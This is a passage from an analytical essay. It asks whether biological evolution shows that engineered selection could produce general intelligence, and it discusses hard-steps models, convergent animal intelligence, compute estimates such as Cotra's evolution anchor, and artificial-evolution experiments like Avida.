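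The problem is that the assumption leads to this conclusion with almost no evidence from biology. It also has implications that many people reject. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that we live in it. Self-sampling has a problem too, because its answers can depend on the choice of reference class. If the class contains only people who already know that they are in a low-numbered room, the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

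For those who reject self-indication, the existence of humans does not change the odds. Some other facts about evolution still can, because the selection effect covers only what observers need in order to exist. Echolocation in bats, for example, was not necessary for humans to exist. If we were unsure whether echolocation evolves on 1% or 100% of planets like Earth, finding it here would favour the higher figure by 100 to 1.

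### Intelligence in other lineages

Intelligent animals outside the human line are evidence of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom give three main examples of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop a similar trait.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
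| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, passing on patterns of tool use, deceiving rivals about hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, passing the mirror test |

Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec describes a film of an octopus faced with a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. The octopus probed the bowl repeatedly, going back to its lair between attempts, then came out, gripped the bowl with three arms and pulled out the cork with another.

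The octopus is the most informative case, because its last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Nearly everything that makes an octopus clever must have evolved separately. Elephants are less informative, since they and humans both inherited a mammalian brain. Birds fall in between. Moravec notes that their more advanced kinds of learning rely on forebrain regions that mammals lack, which suggests that such learning evolved in more than one way.

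Convergence counts against particular ways intelligence could be hard to evolve. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that the path to human intelligence includes one extremely hard step, and divides this equally between the origin of life, the first neurons, the growth of simple nervous systems into clever brains, and the move from clever animals to humans. If the intelligence of octopuses and crows rules out the third step, the total falls from 40% to 33%. It would fall much further for someone who had put most of the probability on that step.

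The remaining possibilities are harder to test. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once according to Shulman and Bostrom, and they might have inherited some other lucky feature that nobody has noticed. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages and look very different, but all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which a common ancestor already had.

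Clever animals may also have brains that could not be scaled up to human-level intelligence. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but their methods don't easily transfer to other tasks. If an octopus's brain has similar limits, the fact that it evolved easily is little evidence that human-level intelligence could too. But the animals in the table seem much less specialised than a chess program, so this objection only weakens the evidence.

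No other living species has human-level intelligence. That would be surprising if evolving from crow-level to human-level intelligence were easy, unless the first species to do it stops others from following. Humans have caused many extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool user, so the first technological species on any planet might usually be the only one.

### Hard steps

In 1983, Carter concluded from the timing of evolution that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet has. He noted that evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation and that the Sun would burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total, though nothing obvious connects these figures. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than the Sun provides, it should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it typically took much longer, most planets would run out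 of time, and on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear after a good part of the available time had passed. Carter took humans' late arrival as evidence for the second case.

In Carter's model, the delay comes from a few hard steps, which are innovations that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares them to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

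The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the model with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, and take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open on average. Other people learn of the attempt only if all five locks open in time. In those rare successes, the two easy locks take about as long as usual. The three hard locks each take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 hours, and a lock that normally takes a million years would take about the same time.

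Hanson's *New Hard Steps Results* gives the condition for this, which is that each step has a constant chance of happening per unit of time. The reason is easiest to see when every step is very hard. Success is then about equally unlikely at every moment, so in the histories that do succeed, the steps fall like points scattered at random across the available time. If there are n points, they divide the time T into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. The expected time of the last step is therefore

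T × n / (n + 1)

and the gap between the last step and the end is, on average, as long as the gaps between steps. With one hard step, observers should expect to appear halfway through the habitable period, and with two, two-thirds of the way through. Carter used a period of 10 billion years in 1983 and concluded that there was at least one hard step but probably not more than two. (Shulman and Bostrom give Carter's limit as three.)

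Later climate models indicated that the brightening Sun would make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, long before the Sun stops burning steadily. That puts humans much nearer the end of the habitable period, which fits a larger number of steps. Carter therefore raised his estimate in 2007 to between four and eight steps, with six as perhaps the best fit.

The formula also limits how many steps there can have been. The chance that a successful planet finishes all n steps by time t is (t/T)<sup>n</sup>. Hanson assumed that 1.1 billion years remain, and found that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets with intelligent life would have produced it as early as Earth did, which matches (4.4/5.5)<sup>7</sup>. That chance is too high to rule out seven steps. But it falls to about 1% for 20 steps and two in ten billion for 100, so luck cannot have sped up evolution at hundreds of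 separate points.

*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo a step. Shulman and Bostrom note that such disasters could make the simple model underestimate the number of hard steps, though they expect the error to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe.

For artificial intelligence, when the hard steps occurred matters more than how many there were, since engineers do not have to reinvent cells. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. If there were seven hard steps and the last happened recently, the other six would be scattered over the previous 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in the last six million would be about 0.8%. The same calculation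 gives a 56% chance that at least one fell in the 560 million years since the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses. Timing is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to get from a worm's nervous system to an ape's brain, and convergent evolution is better evidence.

The timing of evolutionary steps also does not limit how hard any single step was. Even if the step that separates humans from other apes had an expected waiting time of a trillion years, the dates would look the same.

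### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with nuclei, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

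Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. Earlier or parallel versions of an innovation may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The chloroplasts of plants and algae arose when a more complex cell captured a photosynthetic bacterium, which is a well-known candidate for a one-off event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* captured a different bacterium in a similar way only about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If such a small group had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice. The first lineage to make an innovation can also prevent others from repeating it, by filling the niche or changing the environment.

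Carter struggled to think of a reason why intelligence would arrive late if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that it could not evolve until the atmosphere had enough oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that humans need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, or the last 9% of Earth's history. If Earth became habitable for humans then and stays habitable for another billion years, humans appeared less than a third of the way through that period, which is not especially late.

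Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that each innovation might well have waited for the right conditions, but that Mills and colleagues leave two facts unexplained. First, the universe looks empty, which suggests that something between dead matter and an expanding civilisation is extremely unlikely. Second, the big innovations are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time that remains. The hard-steps model predicts this pattern, which otherwise looks like a coincidence.

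The even spacing is weaker evidence than it appears. The model predicts equal gaps only on average, and Carter notes that the scatter is at least as large as the gaps. Researchers have also chosen the candidates partly for their even spacing. Carter, for instance, assigned two hard steps to each of the long geological eons and one to each of the short ones, partly to make the gaps equal.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. Photosynthesis began perhaps half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells existed for over a billion years before their descendants transformed the planet. If the next step cannot happen during such delays, and the delays add up to Δ, the expected time of the last step becomes

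(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

Watson assumes that T is 5.7 billion years and that humans appeared 80% of the way through. The best fit is four hard steps without delays, or between two and three with 1.5 billion years of delays. In the second case, the most likely candidates in the distant past are photosynthesis and complex cells, neither of which an engineer needs to reproduce.

The remaining step is the appearance of humans. Watson counts it as unlikely because, as far as anyone can tell, a technological species could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues doubt that it was a separate hard step, since tool use, problem-solving, communication and the passing on of learned behaviour all occur in other animals. They add that other human-like species, such as Neanderthals, may have died out because of competition from modern humans.

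Astronomers may eventually use telescopes to test part of this dispute. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly find no such atmosphere produced by life. Neither result would show whether the final transition from ape to human was hard, which matters most for machines.

### The cost of intelligence

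High intelligence may be rare because its benefits seldom outweigh its drawbacks, even if it is not especially hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, and that an animal in a dangerous environment may die before it benefits from what it has learned. They add that much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites.

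*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that general intelligence is wasteful in stable environments and that its long-term survival value is unproven. It notes that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence, whereas *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and already threatens its own survival.

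That comparison is unfair to humans because it sets one species against a lineage of many. Natural selection also favours traits that improve reproduction at the time, as intelligence sometimes does, rather than lineages that will last. Klotz cites a finding that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates. The narrower argument about the drawbacks of intelligence is more convincing. Selection produces intelligence only where its benefits outweigh those drawbacks, and such places may be uncommon.

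The drawbacks of intelligence could also explain some of the delay that Carter attributes to hard steps. Carter calculated that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if strong selection had always favoured changes towards the present outcome. Selection usually favoured other changes, as when the descendants of land animals returned to the sea. An engineer can choose what to reward, and so could avoid this kind of delay. However, the calculation assumes that a path of small, useful changes was available throughout, which Hard Intelligence denies.

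### Culture and human generality

Humans learn much of what they can do from other people. Someone who grew up alone would not invent writing, arithmetic or medicine. Moravec suggested that modern humans are perhaps not the most intelligent animals individually, and that cultural evolution made them so powerful.

Genetic change is too slow to explain how humans went from steam engines to spaceflight. By Carter's formula, a mutation that gives a 1% breeding advantage takes about 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years, to spread through a large population, and industrial technology is only about ten generations old. Genetic change might still explain some of the differences between the earliest *Homo sapiens* and people 50,000 years ago.

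Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because other animals have some of it too. Crows pass on patterns of tool use. Chimpanzees and gorillas that people have taught to sign learn far less than human children do. Humans must therefore have some biological advantage in learning from others, but a simple model suggests that it could have been small. Suppose that each generation of a species invents ten skills and passes on a fixed share of all the skills it has. The stock of skills eventually levels off at

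10 / (1 − share passed on)

If the species passes on half of its skills, its stock of skills levels off at 20. At 90% it reaches 100, and at 99% it reaches 1,000. Improving copying from 90% to 99% would give the species ten times as many skills, even if its members were no better at solving new problems.

If something like this happened, the gap between apes and humans is a poor measure of how difficult the last biological step was. A modest change to an ape's brain could have started a cultural process that produced most of the remaining difference. That process is a kind of selection-like optimisation. Moravec describes culture as trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes from different lines of inquiry, with the advantage that people can predict some results before trying. Human generality would then be the product of natural and cultural selection together, and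 repeating only the biological part would produce a good learner with very little to learn from.

### Are apes and crows weakly general?

Researchers can look for general intelligence in animals by testing many individuals of a species on different tasks. If those that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, can explain much of the variation in scores. Human test scores show a strong general factor.

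Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the animal evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). They concluded that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to show, especially in primates, that the general statistical factor reflects a general ability. In chimpanzees, Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in 2010, but Hopkins, Russell and Schaeffer reported a partly heritable one in 2014.

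A general factor can also appear without any general ability. Suppose a species has ten independent skills and each test draws equally on six of them. Any two tests must share at least two skills, so scores on all the tests will be positively correlated. Differences in health, motivation or fear of the testing room could have the same effect.

A general factor describes differences between individuals, whereas generality is the range of things each individual can do. If all crows were as good as each other at a hundred different tasks, their scores would show no general factor, but every crow would be versatile. A species with a narrow range of abilities could show a strong general factor simply because those abilities all depend on eyesight.

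The case for calling apes and crows weakly general therefore rests on what they can do, particularly in situations their ancestors never faced. Good examples are Betty's hook, made from wire that is not part of a crow's natural environment, and apes learning signs from humans. Both animals fall far short of humans in ability and in how much they can learn, but they can handle more than a fixed set of inherited problems. By this standard, octopuses probably qualify too, and natural selection has produced weakly general systems at least three times from ancestors with much simpler brains.

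## Whether evolution's result carries over to engineered search

The most literal way to use evolution's result is to repeat it on a computer by simulating animals with brains, letting them compete, and repeatedly breeding from the winners until a descendant is generally intelligent. Computers are far too slow to do this in full. How much that matters depends on how closely engineers have to follow evolution. People who roughly agree on how much computation a full simulation would need still disagree about this.

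### The cost of a replay

Researchers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The similar term FLOPS means floating-point operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to replay the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They counted only the activity of neurons, since the expensive part of artificial evolution is usually the scoring, and scoring a brain plausibly means running it. The estimate has three inputs:

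1. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. All other animals together might raise the total to 10<sup>25</sup>.
2. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models could multiply the second figure by up to 10,000, while models that treat groups of neurons as units could divide the first by up to 1,000. The cost per neuron therefore lies between about 1 and 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS.
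3. Fitting a billion years into one year means running everything 10<sup>9</sup> times faster than life.

Multiplying these gives the lowest and highest speeds:

10<sup>25</sup> × 1 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> FLOPS

10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be 10<sup>34</sup>, since 10<sup>31</sup> would be right only if simulating a neuron took a thousandth of an operation per second. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, engineers would wait about 100 years for a machine with 10<sup>31</sup> FLOPS and about 120 for one with 10<sup>34</sup>.

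An engineer should be able to do much better than a plain replay of evolution. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot exploit similarities between the effects of different mutations. An engineer can avoid both kinds of waste, reward intelligence directly, and set tests that get harder in small steps. If the search gets stuck, the engineer can make it explore more widely. The engineer may also be able to judge a creature's competence from a short test instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation these changes would save, but suggested that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The table shows what would remain of the total, which is the speed multiplied by the 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds in a year.

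| Savings | Cheapest replay (FLOP) | Most expensive replay (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>46</sup> |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

For comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With the largest savings, even the most demanding replay would need no more compute than that run, and a laptop could finish the least demanding one within a day. Nobody has evolved a general intelligence on a laptop, so either the savings are smaller or the simplest neuron models leave out something important. The range is still too wide to say whether an efficient replay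 is feasible now or a century away.

The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple artificial world would probably be enough, and might even work better than a copy of nature, because engineers could design it to reward abstract reasoning. Putting the simulated brains into real robots would avoid the need for a virtual world, but the physical world can't run faster than real time, so important stages could take millions of years. The estimate also excludes the extra computation needed if intelligence usually fails to evolve on planets like Earth. In that case, an engineer would have to replay many planets' worth of evolution to get it reliably.

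### The evolution anchor

The best-known total, about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Transformative AI means software with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra calls the figure the evolution anchor.

The estimate assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, which performs perhaps 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second, and that about 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at a time. Together they would have performed 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, which Cotra multiplies by the roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds that neurons have existed. Today's humans perform nearly as many operations a second as the worms, but humans did not exist for most of evolutionary history.

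The result is close to 3 × 10<sup>41</sup>, the lowest figure for a full replay in the table above. That agreement is partly luck, because it depends on choosing the simplest of Shulman and Bostrom's neuron models. With an electrically realistic model, their total would be about a million times larger.

Cotra did not think engineers would need this much computation. The evolution anchor is one of six, and Cotra weighted each by how likely it seemed to be the right guide. A task's horizon is roughly how long a system has to act before anyone can tell how well it did.

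| Anchor | What it assumes | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about 1,000 times what a brain computes by age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with tasks of seconds to minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | Tasks of a year or more, but only as many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with tasks of hours to days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
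| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with tasks of about a year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | Training costs about as much as all animal brains have computed | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. The lifetime figure is adjusted upward because companies could already afford much smaller runs and had not produced transformative AI with them.

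*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of the 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP figure. Most object that the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. One critic put this at roughly 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, which is too small to affect the total. Another put it at 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP, assuming a molecule-by-molecule simulation of the whole Earth. Allowing for the possibility that Earth was lucky to produce intelligence raised the estimate by as much as six orders of magnitude.

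Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to find an upper bound by converting the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun into operations. Assuming the efficiency of the human brain, they got 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their result is hard to reproduce. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts, and a brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations from each joule. A billion years of sunlight would therefore provide enough energy for nearly 3 × 10<sup>47</sup> operations, and an upper bound that high doesn't narrow the estimate.

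### Does the total matter?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects all such anchors in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of mostly imaginary dialogues. In one, set around 2006, someone calculates that evolution needed about 10<sup>43</sup> operations to produce the human brain, and concludes that AGI is far off. Yudkowsky's character replies that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Chips and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything, and the same is true of computation. The amount of computation AGI requires falls as its builders learn more. Evolution worked without any knowledge, so the amount it used is little guide to what a knowledgeable builder would need.

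This is a good objection to using 10<sup>41</sup> as a best guess, but a weaker one to using it as a ceiling. Cotra gives about a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough. Once engineers have enough compute for the most wasteful method, they will probably have used it or found one that needs less, and the ceiling holds whichever method they find. The 20-watt figure cannot serve as a ceiling in this way, because evolution's method has worked at least once, while nobody knows how to build a mind that runs on 20 watts.

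Yudkowsky replies to Cotra's network anchors that an upper bound on compute holds only if the method behind it works, and that a compute-heavy method may fail however much compute it gets. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's exact design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large it became. The equivalent doubts about the evolution anchor are whether Earth was lucky to produce intelligence and whether a simulated environment can be rich enough while taking little compute to run. Neither question has an agreed answer, so 10<sup>41</sup> is an uncertain upper bound at best.

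Later events support each side on a different point. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that larger training runs kept producing better models in a mostly predictable way, without the change of paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. But the largest error in the forecast was Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make each operation about 1.3 times as useful every year, when the actual factor was about 3. Dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon one would barely have changed the result. What the builders knew therefore affected the forecast more than the choice of biological comparison, much as Yudkowsky had argued.

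### How far short are present training runs?

The evolution anchor is about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> times as large as the Grok 4 training run. At Cotra's rate of 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, the run equals about 50 seconds of evolution, and a run with a thousand times as much computation would equal about 14 hours.

According to Epoch AI, the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another 20 years of such growth would close the gap of 14 orders of magnitude, but would require enormous increases in spending, electricity and chip production. A Microsoft site in Atlanta could do about 70 GPT-4-scale training runs in the time that GPT-4's own training took (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A 70-fold increase covers less than two of the 14 orders of magnitude.

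The shortfall shows that nobody can repeat evolution by brute force, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on very large savings in computation. It does not show that engineers need 10<sup>14</sup> times more computation to reach general intelligence. Cotra makes this point with AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a second's worth of evolution. If engineers got no more from each operation than evolution did, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny creatures like jellyfish. Playing StarCraft well is a narrow skill, so AlphaStar is better evidence that engineers can save computation on particular abilities than that they can save as much on generality. Language models are broader, but they learn from human writing, which makes them harder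 to compare with evolution.

### Does training resemble evolution or growing up?

Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in its first 32 years, 10<sup>17</sup> times fewer than evolution performed. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as many operations as a brain does in 32 years. Training computation is therefore far too small if training corresponds to evolution, but already ample if it corresponds to an individual's learning.

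Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that individual learning is a better analogy. Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained model. Evolution's only counterpart is the engineers themselves. Byrnes accepts that AI development may involve an automated outer search, but predicts that this search will not both do most of the design work and produce a system that is generally intelligent without further help from the search.

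One of Byrnes's reasons is historical. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds but did not breed flying machines over many generations. People also wrote every major learning algorithm. For example, AlphaStar's designers devised every component of its complicated training procedure, except perhaps for a few adjustable settings.

A second reason is that automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm can take weeks to run, so testing millions of variants is impractical. Byrnes also thinks it is simple enough to write by hand, because it rests on a few simple principles, such as that things seen before will probably appear again.

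Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, also classes deep learning with lifetime learning, but thinks that researchers neglect evolutionary methods. The reason is that evolution had roughly a billion times longer than an individual has to learn, and did most of the computation behind human intelligence. One of Hannun's proposals is to begin a simulation at the equivalent of the first large multicellular organisms, which were still simple but already had most of the mechanisms of evolution. Another is to let the rules of mutation and reproduction evolve too.

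Byrnes and Hannun differ mainly over whether people can write a good enough learning algorithm by hand. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which is tiny compared with a brain's 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> connections, so whatever evolution found has a fairly compact description. This somewhat favours Byrnes. But a compact program can still be extremely hard to find, as universal search illustrates, and Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design anything as compact and powerful as the genome. The success of language models since 2021 is better evidence for Byrnes, because people wrote the algorithms that train them.

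Byrnes's comparison fits less well in other respects. By Cotra's count, GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may be born with a sense of what faces look like or how objects move, whereas a network usually starts with random weights. Some of the extra training presumably teaches a network what a baby inherits from evolution, so training corresponds to part of evolution as well as to an individual's learning.

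The comparison also fails after training. People keep learning all their lives, and Byrnes expects AGI to do the same, with its learning algorithm still running while it thinks. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) says current networks are bad at this. A network trained on a new task tends to lose its ability on old ones unless the old data is mixed in again. Most language models avoid the problem by keeping their weights fixed and learning in context. That makes them more like evolution's products, because an automated search found this way of learning and the models can use it without further search.

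Byrnes acknowledged GPT-3 as a partial exception of this kind, but doubted that its form of learning would be enough for AGI. By 2026, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, models could do many tasks that take a person hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a day. Learning with fixed weights therefore goes further than GPT-3 suggested, but this does not refute Byrnes, since such models may still fall short of general intelligence.

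### Evolution's slow outer loop

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution is a poor guide to training because its outer loop, natural selection, adjusts a genome only once a generation. In between, a brain can learn for a billion seconds or more, and almost everything it has learned disappears when it dies, except what it has passed on to others. By contrast, ordinary training changes the weights after every batch of examples, and the next batch starts from the result.

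A network trained on a library already has much of the benefit that humans gained from culture, so it need not make a similar leap in ability. This difference weakens predictions about the pace of progress.

The difference is less of a problem for the claim that selection-like optimisation can produce general intelligence. All else being equal, a process that keeps more of what it learns should be more capable than evolution. However, evolution's slow loop might be one of the reasons it produced general intelligence. The genome has less than one bit for every 10,000 connections in the brain, so it could not have stored the answers to most of life's problems even if natural selection had found them. Evolution therefore had to build something that could learn. Gradient descent writes directly into billions of weights and can store many answers there, so it is under less pressure to build a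 general learner. If the slow loop did contribute to general intelligence, a faster loop would need some other source of pressure, such as a very wide range of tasks.

Other writers treat evolution as a real precedent. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their main example of an optimisation process that produced another optimiser, humans, and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares also describes it as an outer process that produced a general problem-solver. Most of the objections above do not affect their claim, which requires only one case in which a process that scored results, without understanding them, produced a system that plans and solves new problems. Humans are such a case regardless of how fast evolution ran or how much computation it took.

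Evolution is a single case, so it shows that selection can produce general intelligence but not how likely a particular training run is to do so, especially given the observation selection effect. Predicting the result of training requires identifying which features of evolution mattered. Training shares evolution's selection on results, but most training does not involve a small genome or a physical world full of other evolving animals.

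### Generality inherited from human text

Language models save computation by learning from what people have written, which evolution could not do. This invites the objection that their abilities are inherited from natural selection and so are not a second case of optimisation producing generality. On this view, evolution produced people with general minds, those people wrote the explanations, arguments and solutions on the internet, and a network that learns to predict this text picks up some of their generality.

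Erden makes a version of this argument, saying that language models can handle unusual tasks because their training data already contains relevant patterns. The data has also been unusually easy to use, since people had accumulated an enormous amount of it and predicting the next word requires no labels. An equally versatile robot might need a comparable record of physical interactions, which nobody has. Even with such a record, Erden argues, no model can learn from data that does not exist, which would limit its ability to expand human knowledge.

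The strong form of the last claim is false, because a system can generate its own data by trying things out and scoring the results. In 2025, program search discovered faster algorithms for matrix multiplication that were not in anybody's training set. Erden's point still applies where trials are slow, dangerous or hard to score.

The broader objection, that language models inherit much of their ability from human text, is partly right. But humans inherit much of theirs too, and learning from books doesn't mean that a mathematician lacks general intelligence. The optimisation also has to build something that selects, combines and applies what the text contains, since a library with the same sentences as a training set can't answer a new question. However, humans began their culture without existing texts to learn from, which no language model has had to do.

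Because language models learn from human text, they are much weaker evidence than they first appear that selection-like optimisation can produce general intelligence from scratch. Networks that learn without human text are a cleaner test. The reliance on text hardly matters to an engineer who wants a general system, because the text is available. It does affect comparisons of compute. If the text carries over some of the results of evolution's 10<sup>41</sup> operations, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> does not show that general intelligence can be discovered with that little compute, and may show only that part of it can be copied.

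### Shaping by survival needs

In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, the philosopher Oisín Deery (2020) argues that a natural species' survival needs are both the proper measure of its intelligence and the main influence on it. Evolution does not shape artificial systems, so engineers would have to represent its influence explicitly or replicate it. Deery sees no clear way to do this with classical AI, deep learning or a combination of the two, and concludes that nobody can currently build a system that is intelligent in anything like the way evolved species are.

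Survival is a poor measure of general intelligence because it would rank horseshoe crabs above mathematicians, who have a broader range of abilities.

The claim about shaping is harder to dismiss, but its defenders would need to explain why selection for survival in particular is necessary, since training is also a form of selection. Shulman and Bostrom expect selection on a score that engineers design for reasoning to be more efficient than selection for survival, which also rewards fast instincts and sharp eyesight. Even if Deery is right that systems trained on such a score would not be intelligent in the way animals are, they could still be general. A system without hunger or fear might handle as wide a range of tasks as a person does, by different means.

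Survival has one advantage over most scores that people write, which is that it tests an animal on whatever happens, including things no designer would have thought of. An animal that does well on nine dangers and badly on the tenth may still die. A training score covers only what its designers put into it, so a network can score well and still fail on problems just beyond those it was scored on. If shaping by survival matters for this reason, the remedy is a broader and less predictable set of tests, which would be difficult but not impossible to engineer. Deery's argument would also be much weaker against artificial organisms that must compete for resources to persist, since their needs would shape them in much the way Deery requires.

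## Experiments with artificial evolution

No theorem shows that small improvements can lead from a simple system to a general one, so researchers have to test this by running selection. Some experiments start from almost nothing, such as an empty program, to test whether selection can create general ability. Their results have been interesting but narrow. Other experiments use a language model to write the variants and have produced much stronger results, including new mathematics. But because the language model already has broad abilities, these experiments are weak evidence about how a system becomes general.

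### Digital organisms

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each run began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce. A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 elsewhere. NAND was the only logic operation available as a single instruction, and EQU takes at least five NANDs. A function that needs n NANDs multiplied a program's speed by 2<sup>n</sup>, so EQU made it 32 times faster.

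When Lenski and colleagues rewarded simpler functions as well as EQU, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although those populations produced nearly twice as many variants. No particular simpler function was essential, as EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations when the team withdrew the rewards for one or two functions at a time. Selection therefore required some useful intermediate steps to produce EQU, but many different sets of steps were sufficient.

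This roughly matches Valiant's theory of evolution in phases, except that not every step was an improvement. In the population the team studied most closely, the mutation just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation in this way. Evolution can therefore get past at least some small drops in the score.

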